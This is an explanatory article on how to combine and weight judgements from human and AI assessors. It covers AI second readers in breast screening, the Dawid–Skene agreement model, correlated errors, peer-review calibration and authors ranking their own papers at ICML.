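Screening programmes are short of radiologists, which makes AI attractive as a replacement for the second reader. Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, using past mammograms from 50,000 women at two London centres. They kept the first reader's original decision and replaced the second reader with an AI system from Google. Pairs of human readers then arbitrated under each centre's usual rules, so the AI could send a case to arbitration but had no vote in the arbitration itself.

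The final results with AI were similar to those of two human readers. The arrangement with AI caught 49.2% of the cancers found at screening or over the next 39 months, including those found at the following screening, compared with 48.0% for the two human readers. It correctly cleared 96.8% of healthy women, compared with 96.5%. The number of first and second readings fell by 46%, after allowing for cases the AI couldn't process, while arbitrations rose by 53%. If an arbitration takes five times as long as a single reading, the readers' total time would fall by about 40%.

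The AI had looked more valuable before arbitration, when the first reader or the AI flagged 32% of the cancers that later appeared between screenings, compared with 15% for the two human readers. After arbitration, the figures were 9% and 6%. The arbitrators dismissed 93 cancer cases that the AI had correctly flagged, most of which nobody had found at the original screening. They also dismissed 2,307 of its false alarms, or about 25 for every cancer they dismissed.

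Recalling every woman flagged by the first reader or the AI would have caught about 117 more cancers than arbitration did, but it would also have recalled about 3,900 more healthy women. Some of those cancers might still have been missed, because in about half of the dismissed cancer cases where the location was known, the AI had marked the wrong part of the breast. The arbitrators could also look at a woman's earlier mammograms, which the AI didn't use and which were available for three quarters of the dismissed cancer cases.

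A better compromise might be to give more weight to the AI's strongest warnings. Warren and colleagues suggest sending women straight to recall when the AI is very confident, and showing arbitrators how confident it is about each suspicious area. The arbitrators in their study saw only marks on the image, so they couldn't tell a borderline warning from a strong one.

In other programmes, the AI influences how much human attention a case gets. According to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*, an AI in a Swedish trial of 105,934 women scored mammograms from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The AI also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports 29% more cancers detected and 44% less reading work than standard double reading.

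HealthDay's *AI-supported mammography screening noninferior to double reading for interval cancer rate* (2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The counts were roughly 82 and 93, a difference that could be due to chance. The trial is good evidence that the AI can save work without causing more missed cancers, but weaker evidence that it prevents them. The trial also can't separate the benefit of the risk scores from that of the marks.

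Some researchers do give the AI an explicit weight. In *Deep learning-based automated detection of fetal corpus callosum abnormalities in prenatal ultrasound*, the AI got 70% of the weight when paired with a junior doctor and 50% with a senior one. The AI was 97% accurate, junior doctors 90.1% and senior doctors 96.8%. The researchers set the weights by seniority, but they roughly match log-odds weights based on these accuracies, which would give the AI about 61% and 50%. Combining the AI with senior doctors raised their accuracy to 98.1%, but the comparison used only 100 cases, half of them abnormal, so the gain is about one case.

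### Weighting doctors and language models together

In *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (2025), Zöller, Berger and colleagues came closer to weighting assessors by their record. They combined doctors' answers to 2,133 cases from the Human Diagnosis Project with answers from five language models, again giving more points to diagnoses ranked higher on each list. They learned the weights on a fifth of the cases and tested them on the rest.

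Every member of a group started with a weight of 1. For each training case, members who got it right gained weight equal to the share of the group that got it wrong. In a group of five, the only member to find the correct diagnosis would gain 0.8, but if four members found it, each would gain 0.2. Like contribution weighting in forecasting, this method gives more weight to people and models that are right when others are wrong.

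These weights usually beat equal ones, but even with equal weights, mixed groups generally outperformed individual doctors and models. All five models together did better than 85% of the doctors, yet adding a single doctor still improved the results. The models tended to make the same mistakes, while doctors made different ones. When a model left the correct diagnosis off its list, an individual doctor included it 30% to 38% of the time. A doctor with a worse record than the models could therefore still deserve some weight.

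The models dated from 2023 and early 2024, and newer ones are much more capable, so the best weight for a doctor's answer is probably smaller now. The platform's editors chose cases partly for their teaching value, which may have made the gains larger than they would be in a clinic. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* cites a meta-analysis of 52 healthcare studies in which teams of clinicians and AI outperformed both the clinicians alone and the AI alone less often than expected. In such teams, the clinician often sees the AI's answer and decides how far to trust it. Zöller and colleagues avoided this by collecting the answers separately and combining them with a formula.

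Zöller and colleagues could give each model its own weight because every model had answered every case. The doctors all had to share one weight because many had diagnosed few or none of the training cases, so the best doctor counted no more than the worst. Zöller and colleagues say that using their method in practice would require reliable knowledge of people's past performance, or at least of how similar their past decisions were to one another's. The Dawid–Skene model also uses this similarity as a clue to reliability.

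## Can reliability be inferred from agreement alone?

An organiser may have many judgements of the same items but no correct answers to score assessors against. If most assessors are competent, one who often disagrees with the others is probably making more mistakes than they are. Dawid and Skene (1979) turned this idea into a statistical method in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*. They designed it for patients' records, which contain errors that can't be checked against known true answers.

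Liu, Steyvers and Ihler report in *Scoring Workers in Crowdsourcing* that such methods can estimate people's reliability almost as accurately as an organiser who has all the answers, and much more accurately than people can rate themselves. But the methods depend on assumptions that often don't hold for real panels.

### How the Dawid–Skene model works

The model treats every item's true answer as unknown and gives each assessor their own error rates. For yes-or-no questions, these are the share of true cases the assessor misses and the share of non-cases they wrongly flag. An organiser who knew the answers could count each assessor's errors, and one who knew the error rates could work out the most probable answers. Since the organiser knows neither, the method alternates between the two:

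1. Guess the answers, usually by majority vote.
2. Estimate each assessor's error rates as if the guesses were right.
3. Use those rates to recalculate how probable each answer is.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

Dawid and Skene studied five anaesthetists who rated patients' fitness for surgery on a four-point scale, as Walter and Irwig (1988), in *Estimation of Test Error Rates, Disease Prevalence and Relative Risk*, describe. Here is a smaller, invented version, in which five anaesthetists say whether each of eight patients is fit for surgery:

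| Patient | Jon | Kim | Lea | Max | Nia | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| 2 | no | no | yes | no | no | no |
| 3 | yes | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
| 4 | no | no | no | no | yes | no |
| 5 | yes | yes | no | no | yes | yes |
| 6 | no | no | no | yes | yes | no |
| 7 | yes | yes | no | yes | no | yes |
| 8 | yes | yes | no | no | no | no |

To simplify the arithmetic, suppose that fit and unfit patients are equally common and that each anaesthetist is as accurate on fit patients as on unfit ones. The organiser also shrinks the estimates by adding one imaginary right answer and one imaginary wrong answer to every record.

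In the first round, Jon and Kim match the majority on seven of the eight patients, so their estimated accuracy is (7 + 1)/(8 + 2) = 0.8. The other three match it on five patients, so theirs is 0.6. Jon and Kim each get a log-odds weight of 1.39, and the others each get 0.41. On patient 8, Jon and Kim's combined 2.77 outweighs the others' 1.22, and the answer changes to yes, with a probability of 83%.

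In the second round, each vote counts as a fraction of a right answer, equal to the probability the first round gave that answer. A yes on patient 8, for example, counts as 0.83 of a right answer and a no as 0.17. Jon and Kim's estimated accuracy rises to 0.84 and the others' falls to 0.52. The probability that patient 8 is fit rises to 96%. Further rounds settle at about 0.89 for Jon and Kim and 0.50 for the others, whose votes then get no weight.

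Jon and Kim gained their influence by agreeing with each other on all eight patients. They may be the two best anaesthetists on the panel, but the table doesn't rule out that they trained under the same consultant and picked up the same mistakes.

### What the model needs from the data

With yes-or-no questions, the model needs at least three assessors. Walter and Irwig explain this by counting. Three assessors can produce eight patterns of votes, whose frequencies provide seven independent pieces of information. This matches the number of unknowns, which are two error rates for each assessor and the share of items that are true cases. Two assessors provide only three pieces of information for five unknowns. The 2026 paper *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* had only two AI classifiers to combine, so it used 400 human-labelled examples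 to set the model's starting values.

Walter and Irwig also applied the model to real votes. Three radiologists had looked for pleural thickening, a scarring of the lining around the lungs, in chest X-rays of 1,692 men who worked in asbestos mines and mills. All three cleared 1,513 men, all three flagged 34, and they disagreed about the other 145. If the majority was always right, the radiologists missed 15%, 25% and 16% of cases. The model's estimates were 24%, 36% and 25%. Treating the majority as correct makes radiologists look better than they are because, when two of them miss a case, it counts the man as healthy and the third radiologist's correct answer as a false alarm.

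The second radiologist seems to have missed the most cases, but these estimates have standard errors of 11 to 17 percentage points. Only about 90 of the 1,692 men had the condition, according to the model, so there was little information about missed cases. Walter and Irwig add that the first and third radiologists might have made some of the same errors, which would make the second look worse.

The procedure can also stop at a poor solution. Dawid and Skene call it slow but sure, because every round improves the fit to the votes or leaves it unchanged. However, *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) notes that the quality of the final solution is hard to guarantee. Organisers can run the method from several starting points and keep the solution that best fits the votes.

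When its assumptions hold, the Dawid–Skene model can do noticeably better than a majority vote. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) reports simulations with five expert and seven mediocre annotators. With three labels per item, a majority vote recovered 85.4% of the true labels and Dawid–Skene recovered 88.7%. When annotators' error rates depended on the true category, the figures were 79.4% and 88.1%. Giving each annotator a single reliability weight did no better than a majority vote in either case, so the gain came from modelling each annotator's particular mistakes. Real annotators may label too few items to estimate those mistakes, as most of the app users who sorted skin lesions did.

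### Does similarity to others predict accuracy?

An organiser can use the same idea without fitting a model. In *How to detect high-performing individuals and groups*, Kurvers, Herzog and colleagues (2019) measured each person's *decision similarity*, which is the percentage of cases on which they made the same yes-or-no decision as another member of the pool, averaged over all the other members.

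The argument for inferring reliability from agreement starts with two people whose accuracies are p and q and whose errors are unrelated. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, which has probability pq + (1 − p)(1 − q). If q is 0.7, someone with an accuracy of 0.9 will agree with the second person 66% of the time, and someone with an accuracy of 0.6 only 54% of the time. In general, the gap in agreement equals the gap in accuracy multiplied by 2q − 1, so the more accurate person agrees more as long as q is above one half.

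The researchers tested the prediction on four sets of decisions:

| Task | People | Cases | Correlation between similarity and accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalling women after a mammogram | 101 radiologists | 155 | 0.56 |
| Recognising melanoma | 40 dermatologists | 108 | 0.83 |
| Forecasting world events | 90 forecasters | 94 | 0.84 |
| Saying which of two US cities is larger | 99 students | 1,000 | 0.84 |

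These are strong correlations for a measure calculated without the correct answers. The mammogram result may be weaker because only 17% of the women had cancer. Similarity there mostly reflects agreement about healthy women, whereas the accuracy measure gave equal weight to women with cancer and healthy women.

Kurvers and colleagues also ran an out-of-sample test, measuring similarity on some cases and accuracy on others. Observing 20 to 30 decisions per person was enough to select a group that performed well above average. Selecting such a group is much easier than telling apart two assessors of similar skill.

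Similarity indicated reliability because good performers resembled one another, while poor performers made different mistakes. Panels of three similar people also made better majority decisions than panels of three dissimilar people, because similar people were more accurate in these data and this outweighed any loss of variety. Among equally accurate people, the less similar panel should still do better, in line with the usual advice to seek diversity.

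The relationship held only on cases that the majority got right. When the majority was wrong, similarity did not identify the people who had the right answer. A high similarity score is therefore a good reason to trust someone on ordinary cases, but not on the cases where a panel most needs help.

### The conditions for trusting agreement

Both methods require assessors to be right more often than not. Suppose three equally accurate assessors make unrelated errors, and any two of them agree 68% of the time. Their accuracy could be either 0.8 or 0.2, since both give 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. The organiser can't tell from the votes whether the panel is competent or usually wrong, and so has to assume that it is competent. One way is to give the model a prior that favours assessors who do better than chance, as Stan's *Data coding and diagnostic accuracy models* recommends.

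Decision similarity ranks people in order of accuracy exactly when the average accuracy of the others stays above one half whichever two people are left out. A high overall average isn't enough. In a pool with accuracies of 0.95, 0.9, 0.45 and 0.45, the average is 0.69, but it falls to 0.45 without the first two people, and the second person has a slightly higher similarity than the first.

The other condition is that errors are independent given the truth. Among patients who really are fit for surgery, learning that Lea got one wrong should not change the chance that Max got the same one wrong, and likewise among unfit patients. If errors are independent in this way and assessors are right more than half the time on average, even a simple majority of a large panel is very reliable. *Snorkel* (2017), which describes a system for combining many rough labels, gives an upper limit on the majority's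 error rate, which is 1.8% for 50 independent assessors with an average accuracy of 0.7.

Even people who have never met can make errors that are not independent. Walter and Irwig point out that everyone finds borderline patients difficult. Koukounari, Jamil and colleagues (2021), in *Latent Class Analysis*, give examples from tests for schistosomiasis, a disease caused by parasitic worms. Several tests can miss the same light infection, and another illness can cause false alarms on two tests that work in a similar way. The model then usually overestimates everyone's accuracy, because it counts shared errors as correct answers.

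AI systems can badly violate this condition. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), all nine AI judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas unrelated errors would have produced fewer than one such item.

### How three biased assessors can take over

Agreement may still rank assessors correctly when they all share errors to the same degree. Kurvers and colleagues simulated panels in which everyone followed one leader's decisions to the same degree, and similarity still predicted accuracy in almost every case. They warn that similarity can stop predicting accuracy when some subgroups share more errors than others, though they found no sign of this in their four data sets.

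Suppose five fact-checkers each judge whether 100 claims are true. Omar, Petra and Quinn rely on the same outdated reference book, so all three are wrong about the same 30 claims. Each of them also makes five mistakes on the other 70. Rosa and Sven use better sources and make ten mistakes each, three among the 30 claims and seven among the other 70. Rosa and Sven are never wrong about the same claim, and no two of the five fact-checkers are wrong about the same claim among the other 70.

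Everyone is right more often than not. But the majority is wrong on all 30 claims, so the method starts from a false standard:

| | True accuracy | Average agreement with the others | Accuracy estimated by Dawid–Skene | Share of the total weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omar, Petra and Quinn, each | 65% | 76% | 95% | 29% |
| Rosa and Sven, each | 90% | 66% | 66% | 6.5% |

Repeating the steps barely changes these figures. Omar, Petra and Quinn together hold 87% of the weight, and the panel judges 70 of the 100 claims correctly. With log-odds weights based on the true accuracies, it would have judged 94 correctly. Decision similarity ranks the five in the same wrong order.

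A better starting point would not help. Even if the organiser started the method with the correct answers to all 100 claims, it would begin to mark down Rosa and Sven in the fourth round. The model assumes independent errors, and under that assumption the best explanation for three people agreeing this often is that they are nearly always right.

A careful organiser could notice a problem, because Rosa and Sven agree on 80 claims but would agree on about 55 if they really had accuracies of 66% and unrelated errors. This mismatch could mean either that Rosa and Sven share errors or that the other three do. To tell which, the organiser needs outside knowledge, such as which reference book each person uses.

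Medical statisticians also have difficulty finding which diagnostic tests share errors. *Latent Class Log‐Linear Models for Estimating Diagnostic Test Accuracy* (Okkaoglu, Welton and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that the usual checks of model fit do not reliably identify such tests. In the paper's simulations, specifying which pairs of tests had linked errors gave much better estimates of accuracy than assuming that all the tests' errors were independent. That information can come from how the tests work. For example, two antibody tests for the same infection will both tend to miss patients who have few antibodies.

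If the fact-checkers' organiser knew about the shared book, the bloc method would work well. Omar, Petra and Quinn would share one vote, decided by majority, and Rosa and Sven would get one each. Dawid–Skene would then estimate accuracies of about 71% for the bloc and 89% for the other two, close to the true figures of 70% and 90%. The panel would be right about 94 claims.

### What a few known answers add

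An organiser who doesn't know which assessors share errors can check some answers to find out which side to believe. On 24 of the 100 claims, Rosa and Sven agree with each other and disagree with the other three, and Rosa and Sven are right every time. A random sample of 20 claims would typically include about five of these 24, and the chance of including at least one is more than 99%.

The panel's accuracy also depends on how the organiser uses the 20 answers. Suppose Omar, Petra and Quinn each get 13 of them right, and Rosa and Sven each get 18. If the organiser computed weights from these scores alone, Rosa and Sven would outvote the other three whenever they agreed with each other, and the panel would be right about 94% of the time. If the organiser instead ran Dawid–Skene on all 100 claims, with the 20 correct answers filled in, it would estimate the accuracy of Omar, Petra and Quinn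 at 89%, because their agreement on the 80 unchecked claims outweighs their poor results on the checked ones. It would estimate Rosa and Sven's accuracy at 71%, and they would be outvoted whenever they disagreed with the other three.

Liu and colleagues describe this trade-off in general terms. Estimating everything jointly uses the data better when the model is right, but may perform poorly when the model is wrong. If the organiser suspects that assessors share errors, it is safer to score them only on the known answers.

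Known answers are needed to detect a bias that all assessors share. In one of Liu and colleagues' data sets, 155 students estimated the prices of 80 household items. If all the students guessed 20% too high, their answers would look the same as those of unbiased students estimating items that cost 20% more. Checking a few real prices would reveal the error, but measuring how closely the students agreed would not.

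Each known-answer question takes time that an assessor could spend on a real one. For numerical estimates, Liu and colleagues calculate that the best number of known-answer questions is roughly the square root of the number of questions each person can answer, so someone with time for 100 should get about ten. If the organiser also has to estimate how much each person's errors vary, the number rises to about 15. Joint estimation needs fewer if its assumptions hold.

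Known answers are especially valuable when true cases are rare. In simulations of schistosomiasis testing, Koukounari and colleagues found that the models fitted poorly when few people were infected, and that reducing the bias in the estimates required a definitive test on some of the patients.

The test questions also have to cover the items on which assessors share errors. If the fact-checkers' organiser happened to take every question from the 70 claims that the outdated book gets right, Omar, Petra and Quinn would score about 93% and Rosa and Sven 90%.

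## Can peer reviewers be weighted when a paper's true quality is unknown?

Peer reviewers are hard to weight by their record because nobody knows a paper's true quality, and reviewers agree so little that their average score is a poor substitute. Zahorodnii and colleagues measured agreement at two conferences in 2023. At Cognitive Computational Neuroscience (CCN), 589 authors scored 527 abstracts, with about nine reviews per abstract. Two reviewers' scores for the same abstract correlated at only 0.16. The correlation was 0.36 at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a large machine-learning conference where reviewers read full papers.

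Agreement between reviewers at ICLR seems to be falling. Arbuzov, Bei and Mosbacker (2026), in *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To*, modelled the scores that reviewers gave before any discussion. They estimate that the correlation between two reviewers' scores for the same paper was 0.27 at the 2023 conference and 0.19 at the 2027 one, whose reviews appeared in late 2026. At 0.19, the average scores of two separate panels of three would correlate at about 0.41. They also simulated the 2027 conference with 32% of papers accepted. A second set of reviewers accepted only 47% of the papers that the first set had accepted, compared with the 32% expected from picking at random.

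In 2021 NeurIPS, another large machine-learning conference, sent 10% of its submissions to two independent committees of reviewers (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023, *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*). According to Arbuzov and colleagues, the two committees' average scores for 882 papers had a correlation of 0.575 before discussion and 0.586 after it. If discussion had revealed the papers' true quality, the correlation should have risen by more than this.

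Discussion makes reviewers of the same paper agree more. At ICLR 2025, the correlation between their recorded scores rose from 0.15 to 0.33. An organiser who scored reviewers against the final consensus would therefore partly measure how willing they were to change their scores.

### Correcting harsh and lenient reviewers

Reviewers disagree partly because they use the scale differently, and an organiser can correct for this without knowing who is reliable. MacKay and colleagues' method estimates the paper values and reviewer biases that together best fit all the scores. It can compare two reviewers who have no paper in common if a chain of shared papers connects them. For example, if Ana and Ben both scored one paper, and Ben and Carl another, the organiser can estimate how harsh Ana is compared with Carl. If the reviewers split into two groups that share no papers, the organiser can't tell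 whether one group was harsher or had worse papers.

MacKay and colleagues simulated 15 assessors scoring 3,000 items on a 100-point scale. With two assessors per item, a plain average was off by about 10 points. Correcting for bias reduced the error to about 6 points with two or three assessors, whereas plain averaging needed more than six assessors to get that low. Giving more weight to scores that assessors said they were confident about reduced the error by about another point.

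Real conferences would probably gain much less. Each simulated assessor scored at least 400 items, which made their bias easy to estimate, while a conference reviewer might score eight papers. The simulated biases also varied as much as the items' true values. In an analysis of NeurIPS 2014 reviews, the variance of reviewers' biases was only 0.19 times the variance in paper quality, while the variance of their remaining errors was 1.01 times the variance in paper quality. On those figures, removing every reviewer's bias perfectly would raise the correlation between two reviewers' scores from 0.45 to 0.50. At CCN, the usual ways of putting scores on a common scale raised the correlation from 0.16 to less than 0.19.

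Reviewers can also differ in how much of the scale they use. Suppose Ana gives two papers 4 and 8, and Ben gives the same papers 5 and 7. Ben's gaps are half the size of Ana's, so if Ben gives a third paper an 8, Ana would probably give it a 10. One shared paper would not have been enough, because it can't separate a harsh reviewer from one who uses a narrow range. *Least Square Calibration for Peer Reviews* (Tan, Bei and colleagues, 2021) proves a general version of this. If scores contain no random error, the organiser can exactly recover the papers' relative quality if reviewers can be merged step by step, with at least two shared papers at each step, into a group that covers every paper. With random errors added, the method still beat the plain average, but it was tested only on synthetic data.

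Reviewers who work on different topics probably have the fewest papers in common, since reviewers mostly read work in their own area. *Reviewer Scores Are Not Comparable Across Research Areas in ML Peer Review* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) examined 50,289 ICLR papers from 2021 to 2026. Among papers with an average score of about 5, acceptance rates averaged 52.6% in the five topics with the highest rates and 6.6% in the five with the lowest.

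That comparison exaggerates the problem, because it compares extremes and pools years with different standards. In 2026 alone, the typical gap in acceptance rate between two topics at that score was 6 percentage points. Chance alone would produce a gap of about that size if each topic had 50 such papers and a true acceptance rate of 30%. But topic still helped predict acceptance after Xu and colleagues allowed for score and year, so some of the difference is probably real. They can't tell whether the area chairs, who oversee the reviews and recommend decisions, were correcting for harsh reviewers, using information that the scores left out, or applying different standards.

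### Weighting reviewers by closeness to the consensus

Correcting for bias leaves reviewers' random errors, which weighting may reduce. Zahorodnii and colleagues tested this on the CCN scores. For each abstract, they measured its reviewers' average squared distance from the average scores of the other abstracts they reviewed, and weighted each reviewer by the inverse of that distance. They then combined the reviewers' weighted scores and compared the result with the abstract's average score from all its reviewers. Weighting reduced the squared error from 0.055 to 0.046, or by 16%.

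This was an out-of-sample test, since the abstract being scored was not used to set the weights. But both the weights and the target were based on consensus scores. If most reviewers share a prejudice, weighting moves the score closer to their mistaken average, and this would count as an improvement in the test.

The method also favours reviewers who stay near the middle of the scale. Suppose the variance of individual scores is 1. A correlation of 0.16 means that about 0.16 of this comes from differences between abstracts and 0.84 from the reviewers. A typical reviewer's average squared distance from the mean of eight others is then about 0.94. A reviewer who read nothing and gave every abstract the conference's average score would have a distance of only 0.26, and would get more than three times the typical reviewer's weight.

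Some of the 16% gain may have come from this. If each abstract had three reviews, pulling every plain average about two thirds of the way towards the conference average would cut the expected squared error by more than half without changing the abstracts' ranking. A conference that accepts the top third needs a better ranking, which a lower squared error doesn't guarantee.

The number of reviews matters too. With three reviews per paper, each reviewer is judged against the opinions of only two others, and in Zahorodnii and colleagues' harsher simulation this kind of weighting then did worse than a plain average. ICLR 2027 had 3.09 reviews per paper when Arbuzov and colleagues examined it, so a conference like that could easily make its decisions worse by weighting reviewers this way.

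Reviewers' records are also short. CCN reviewers scored about eight abstracts each, and a variance estimated from eight errors is typically off by about half. Zahorodnii and colleagues therefore tried weighting reviewers by the scores their own abstracts had received. Across 539 people, these scores had almost no correlation (−0.02) with how close reviewers came to the consensus, and the weights left the error unchanged. Reviewers whose own abstracts had middling scores came closest to the consensus. Both measures are noisy, which could hide a modest relationship, but the result gives conferences no reason to assume that successful authors make reliable reviewers.

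Reviewers' confidence in their own scores is a little more informative. At ICLR 2023, the correlation between two reviewers' scores was 0.24 when both rated their confidence 2 out of 5, and 0.49 when both rated it 5. But only 10% of reviewers were that confident. Confident reviewers also tended to give slightly lower scores, so weighting by confidence would give critical reviews a little more influence.

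### Can people judge the quality of a review?

An organiser can ask people to rate the reviews instead of scoring reviewers against the consensus. Zahorodnii and colleagues simulated a website where each user wrote about three reviews and rated up to ten other users. Three reviews are too few to estimate one person's accuracy, so the simulation grouped reviewers who had received similar ratings and gave everyone in a group the same weight. The weighted scores followed the papers' true quality more closely than plain averages did. A thumbs up or down worked almost as well as a numerical rating.

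The simulated raters made random mistakes but had no shared biases. Goldberg, Stelmakh and colleagues (2023) found in *Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews* that real raters share a bias towards longer reviews. At NeurIPS 2022, 7,740 volunteers rated 9,870 reviews on a 7-point scale. In a randomised trial within the study, the researchers lengthened ten reviews from an average of 268 words to 755 by repeating summaries, copying in the paper's abstract and adding other filler. Each of the 458 participants in the trial rated either the original or the padded version of one review. The padded versions scored 4.29 on average, compared with 3.73 for the originals.

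Authors were also biased towards reviewers who liked their papers. The researchers found 418 cases in which an author had rated both a favourable and an unfavourable review of the same paper, and the two reviews were similar in length and had similar ratings from other people. On average, authors rated the favourable review 1.4 points higher. If a conference turned authors' ratings into weights, lenient reviewers would gain influence over which papers it accepts.

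A conference could ask area chairs and other reviewers, rather than authors, to rate reviews. Their ratings didn't clearly depend on whether a review was favourable, but they were noisy. When two people rated the same two reviews, they disagreed about which was better roughly 30% of the time, compared with 50% for random choices. Goldberg and colleagues' estimates imply a correlation of about 0.34 between two such ratings of the same review. The average of ten ratings would therefore be fairly stable, but averaging can't remove the preference for longer reviews, since most raters seem to share it.

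Editors' ratings of reviews do seem to reflect the reviews' quality to some extent. Goldberg and colleagues cite a study in which reviewers read a made-up medical manuscript with known flaws. Editors tended to give higher ratings to reviews that reported more of the flaws.

### Tests with known answers

A manuscript with planted flaws is a question with a known answer, and teachers use similar questions when students grade one another's work. Students first mark sample assignments that the instructor has already graded, and those whose marks are closest to the instructor's get more weight. Paul and colleagues found such exercises in 21 of the 122 studies they reviewed. In one system, LearnEval, the correlation between students' and instructors' grades rose from 0.19 to 0.72. But students also learn how to apply the grading criteria from the exercises, so weighting may explain only part of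 the improvement.

Conferences lack an instructor whose grade everyone accepts. They could test whether reviewers notice planted errors, but that wouldn't show who can recognise an important idea.

### Rewarding applicants who agree with their peers

Observatories have tried a different arrangement. Astronomers apply for time on a telescope, and a small committee usually ranks the applications. One assessor, who co-wrote *Telescope time without tears* (Merrifield and Saari, 2009), had 113 applications to assess in three weeks. The paper proposed *distributed peer review*, in which everyone who applies must also rank a few competing applications. To encourage careful work, the scheme would move an applicant's own application up a few places if their ranking matched the combined ranking well, and down if it matched badly.

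Merrifield and Saari measure agreement by adding up how many places each application in an applicant's ranking is from its position in the combined ranking. They rescale the total so that a perfect match scores 1 and the reverse order scores 0. With eight applications, swapping two neighbours gives 0.94. They suggest 0.6 as a possible threshold for a reward and 0.3 for a penalty. Someone who ranked eight applications at random would score below 0.3 about 37% of the time and above 0.6 about 7% of the time, so the penalty would give careless applicants some reason to worry, but most of them would escape it in any one round.

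Merrifield and Saari treat the consensus as the goal, because they think there is no objectively correct ranking of, say, a study of quasars and a study of exoplanets. They ask applicants to predict what the community would prefer instead of giving their own view. This is consistent with that position, but an applicant who recognises the value of a strange proposal gets a larger reward for ranking it low. Merrifield and Saari limit the damage by keeping the reward small, so it affects only applications near the cut-off.

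They also considered removing poor reviewers. In a simulation of 100 applicants, 85% ranked competently, 10% ranked at random and 5% deliberately reversed their rankings. Leaving out the applicants whose rankings agreed least with the others' improved the final list. This works because most applicants were competent and made unrelated errors. Inferring reliability from agreement requires the same conditions.

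Observatories adopted distributed review more readily than the reward. *The Gemini Observatory Fast Turnaround Program* (2014) describes a trial with Canadian-led proposals. Applicants' rankings correlated somewhat with the regular committee's grades, and both agreed about the weakest proposals. The proposals the committee liked most weren't in the trial, so it couldn't show whether applicants would recognise the best ones. Gemini then used distributed review for a programme limited to 10% of its telescope time.

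*Distributed peer review enhanced with natural language processing and machine learning* (Kerzendorf, Patat and colleagues, 2020) reports a larger experiment at the European Southern Observatory (ESO). Each of 172 volunteers submitted a proposal and reviewed those of others, with eight reviewers per proposal. The results did not affect who got telescope time, so nobody could gain by agreeing. The researchers drew two separate groups of three reviewers for each proposal. When one group placed a proposal in the top quarter, the other group did too about 40% of the time, compared with 25% expected by chance. ESO's regular reviewers were equally inconsistent before their committee met.

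Kerzendorf and colleagues also asked applicants to rate how helpful the reviews they received were, as a possible basis for rewarding helpful reviewers in future. Applicants whose proposals ranked in the bottom quarter rarely called a review very helpful, which may be the same bias that Goldberg and colleagues found in authors. ESO and ALMA, a radio observatory in Chile, have since adopted distributed review for real allocations, but neither appears to have adopted the reward for agreement.

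### Asking authors to rank their own papers

Authors are biased judges of reviews but know their own work well, so in 2026 the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) asked anyone with several submissions to rank them by quality. The conference compares these rankings with the review scores using the *Isotonic Mechanism*, which changes the reviewers' scores as little as possible to make them follow the author's order (Su and Su, *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for self-ranking in reviews*).

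Suppose an author's four papers get average scores of 8, 7, 4 and 3, but the author thinks the third paper is better than the second. The mechanism keeps the 8 and the 3 and replaces the 7 and the 4 with their average, giving 8, 5.5, 5.5 and 3. If several of a paper's authors submit rankings, the conference averages the adjusted scores that the paper gets from each ranking.

ICML tells area chairs which papers have large differences between the adjusted and original scores, but not which score was higher. The area chair can then look at the reviews again or find another reviewer. The rankings therefore direct attention to doubtful reviews, but they don't automatically decide whether a paper is accepted or change any reviewer's weight. Taking part is optional, and an author who ranks all their papers equally leaves the scores unchanged.

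The conference first collected rankings in 2023, from 1,342 authors with 2,592 submissions. Su and Su describe a test in which the researchers used the rankings to adjust one randomly chosen review score per paper, then compared it with the average of the paper's other scores. *Rejoinder* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the adjustment reduced the squared error from 2.55 to 2.17 for authors with two submissions. The rankings would probably help less in real decisions, which use the average of several reviews, because that average is already more accurate than a single score.

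The researchers also checked the rankings against citations, which reviewers don't determine. Over 16 months, the papers that authors ranked highest received twice as many citations on average as those they ranked lowest. Authors had given their top rank to 17 of the 22 papers with more than 150 citations. Many authors probably had only two or three papers to rank, so chance might have put 7 to 11 of the 22 at the top. The rankings predicted citations better than the review scores did. Authors may promote their favourite papers more, and a popular paper isn't necessarily a good one. Still, this is some of the best evidence that authors know things about their papers that reviewers miss.

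### When authors gain by ranking truthfully

Authors might still lie if they could get more papers accepted that way. *You Are the Best Reviewer of Your Own Papers* proves that authors do best by ranking their papers truthfully if they want to maximise the sum of a convex function of the papers' adjusted scores, meaning that each extra point on a paper is worth at least as much to the author as the point before it.

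Suppose an author has two papers that reviewers score 8 and 4, in line with the author's own opinion. A truthful ranking leaves the scores alone, while a false one changes both to 6. If the value of a score to the author is its square, a convex function, the scores are worth 64 + 16 = 80 after a truthful ranking and only 36 + 36 = 72 after a false one. The mechanism never changes the total of an author's scores, but lying tends to make them more equal, which is bad for an author who benefits most from very high scores.

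But if the conference accepts every paper with a score of at least 6, the author gets one paper accepted by telling the truth and both by lying. Convexity fails here because points above the cut-off are worth nothing to the author.

In *Recommending Best Paper Awards for ML/AI Conferences via the Isotonic Mechanism*, Wen, Su and colleagues (2026) used past decisions at ICLR and NeurIPS to check which case is more realistic. A paper's chance of winning a best-paper award rose at an increasing rate with its score, which fits the convexity condition. Its chance of acceptance levelled off at high scores, which does not fit the condition. Wen and colleagues also prove that if each author can nominate only one paper for an award, truthful ranking is best as long as a higher score never makes the author worse off, which is a much weaker condition than convexity.

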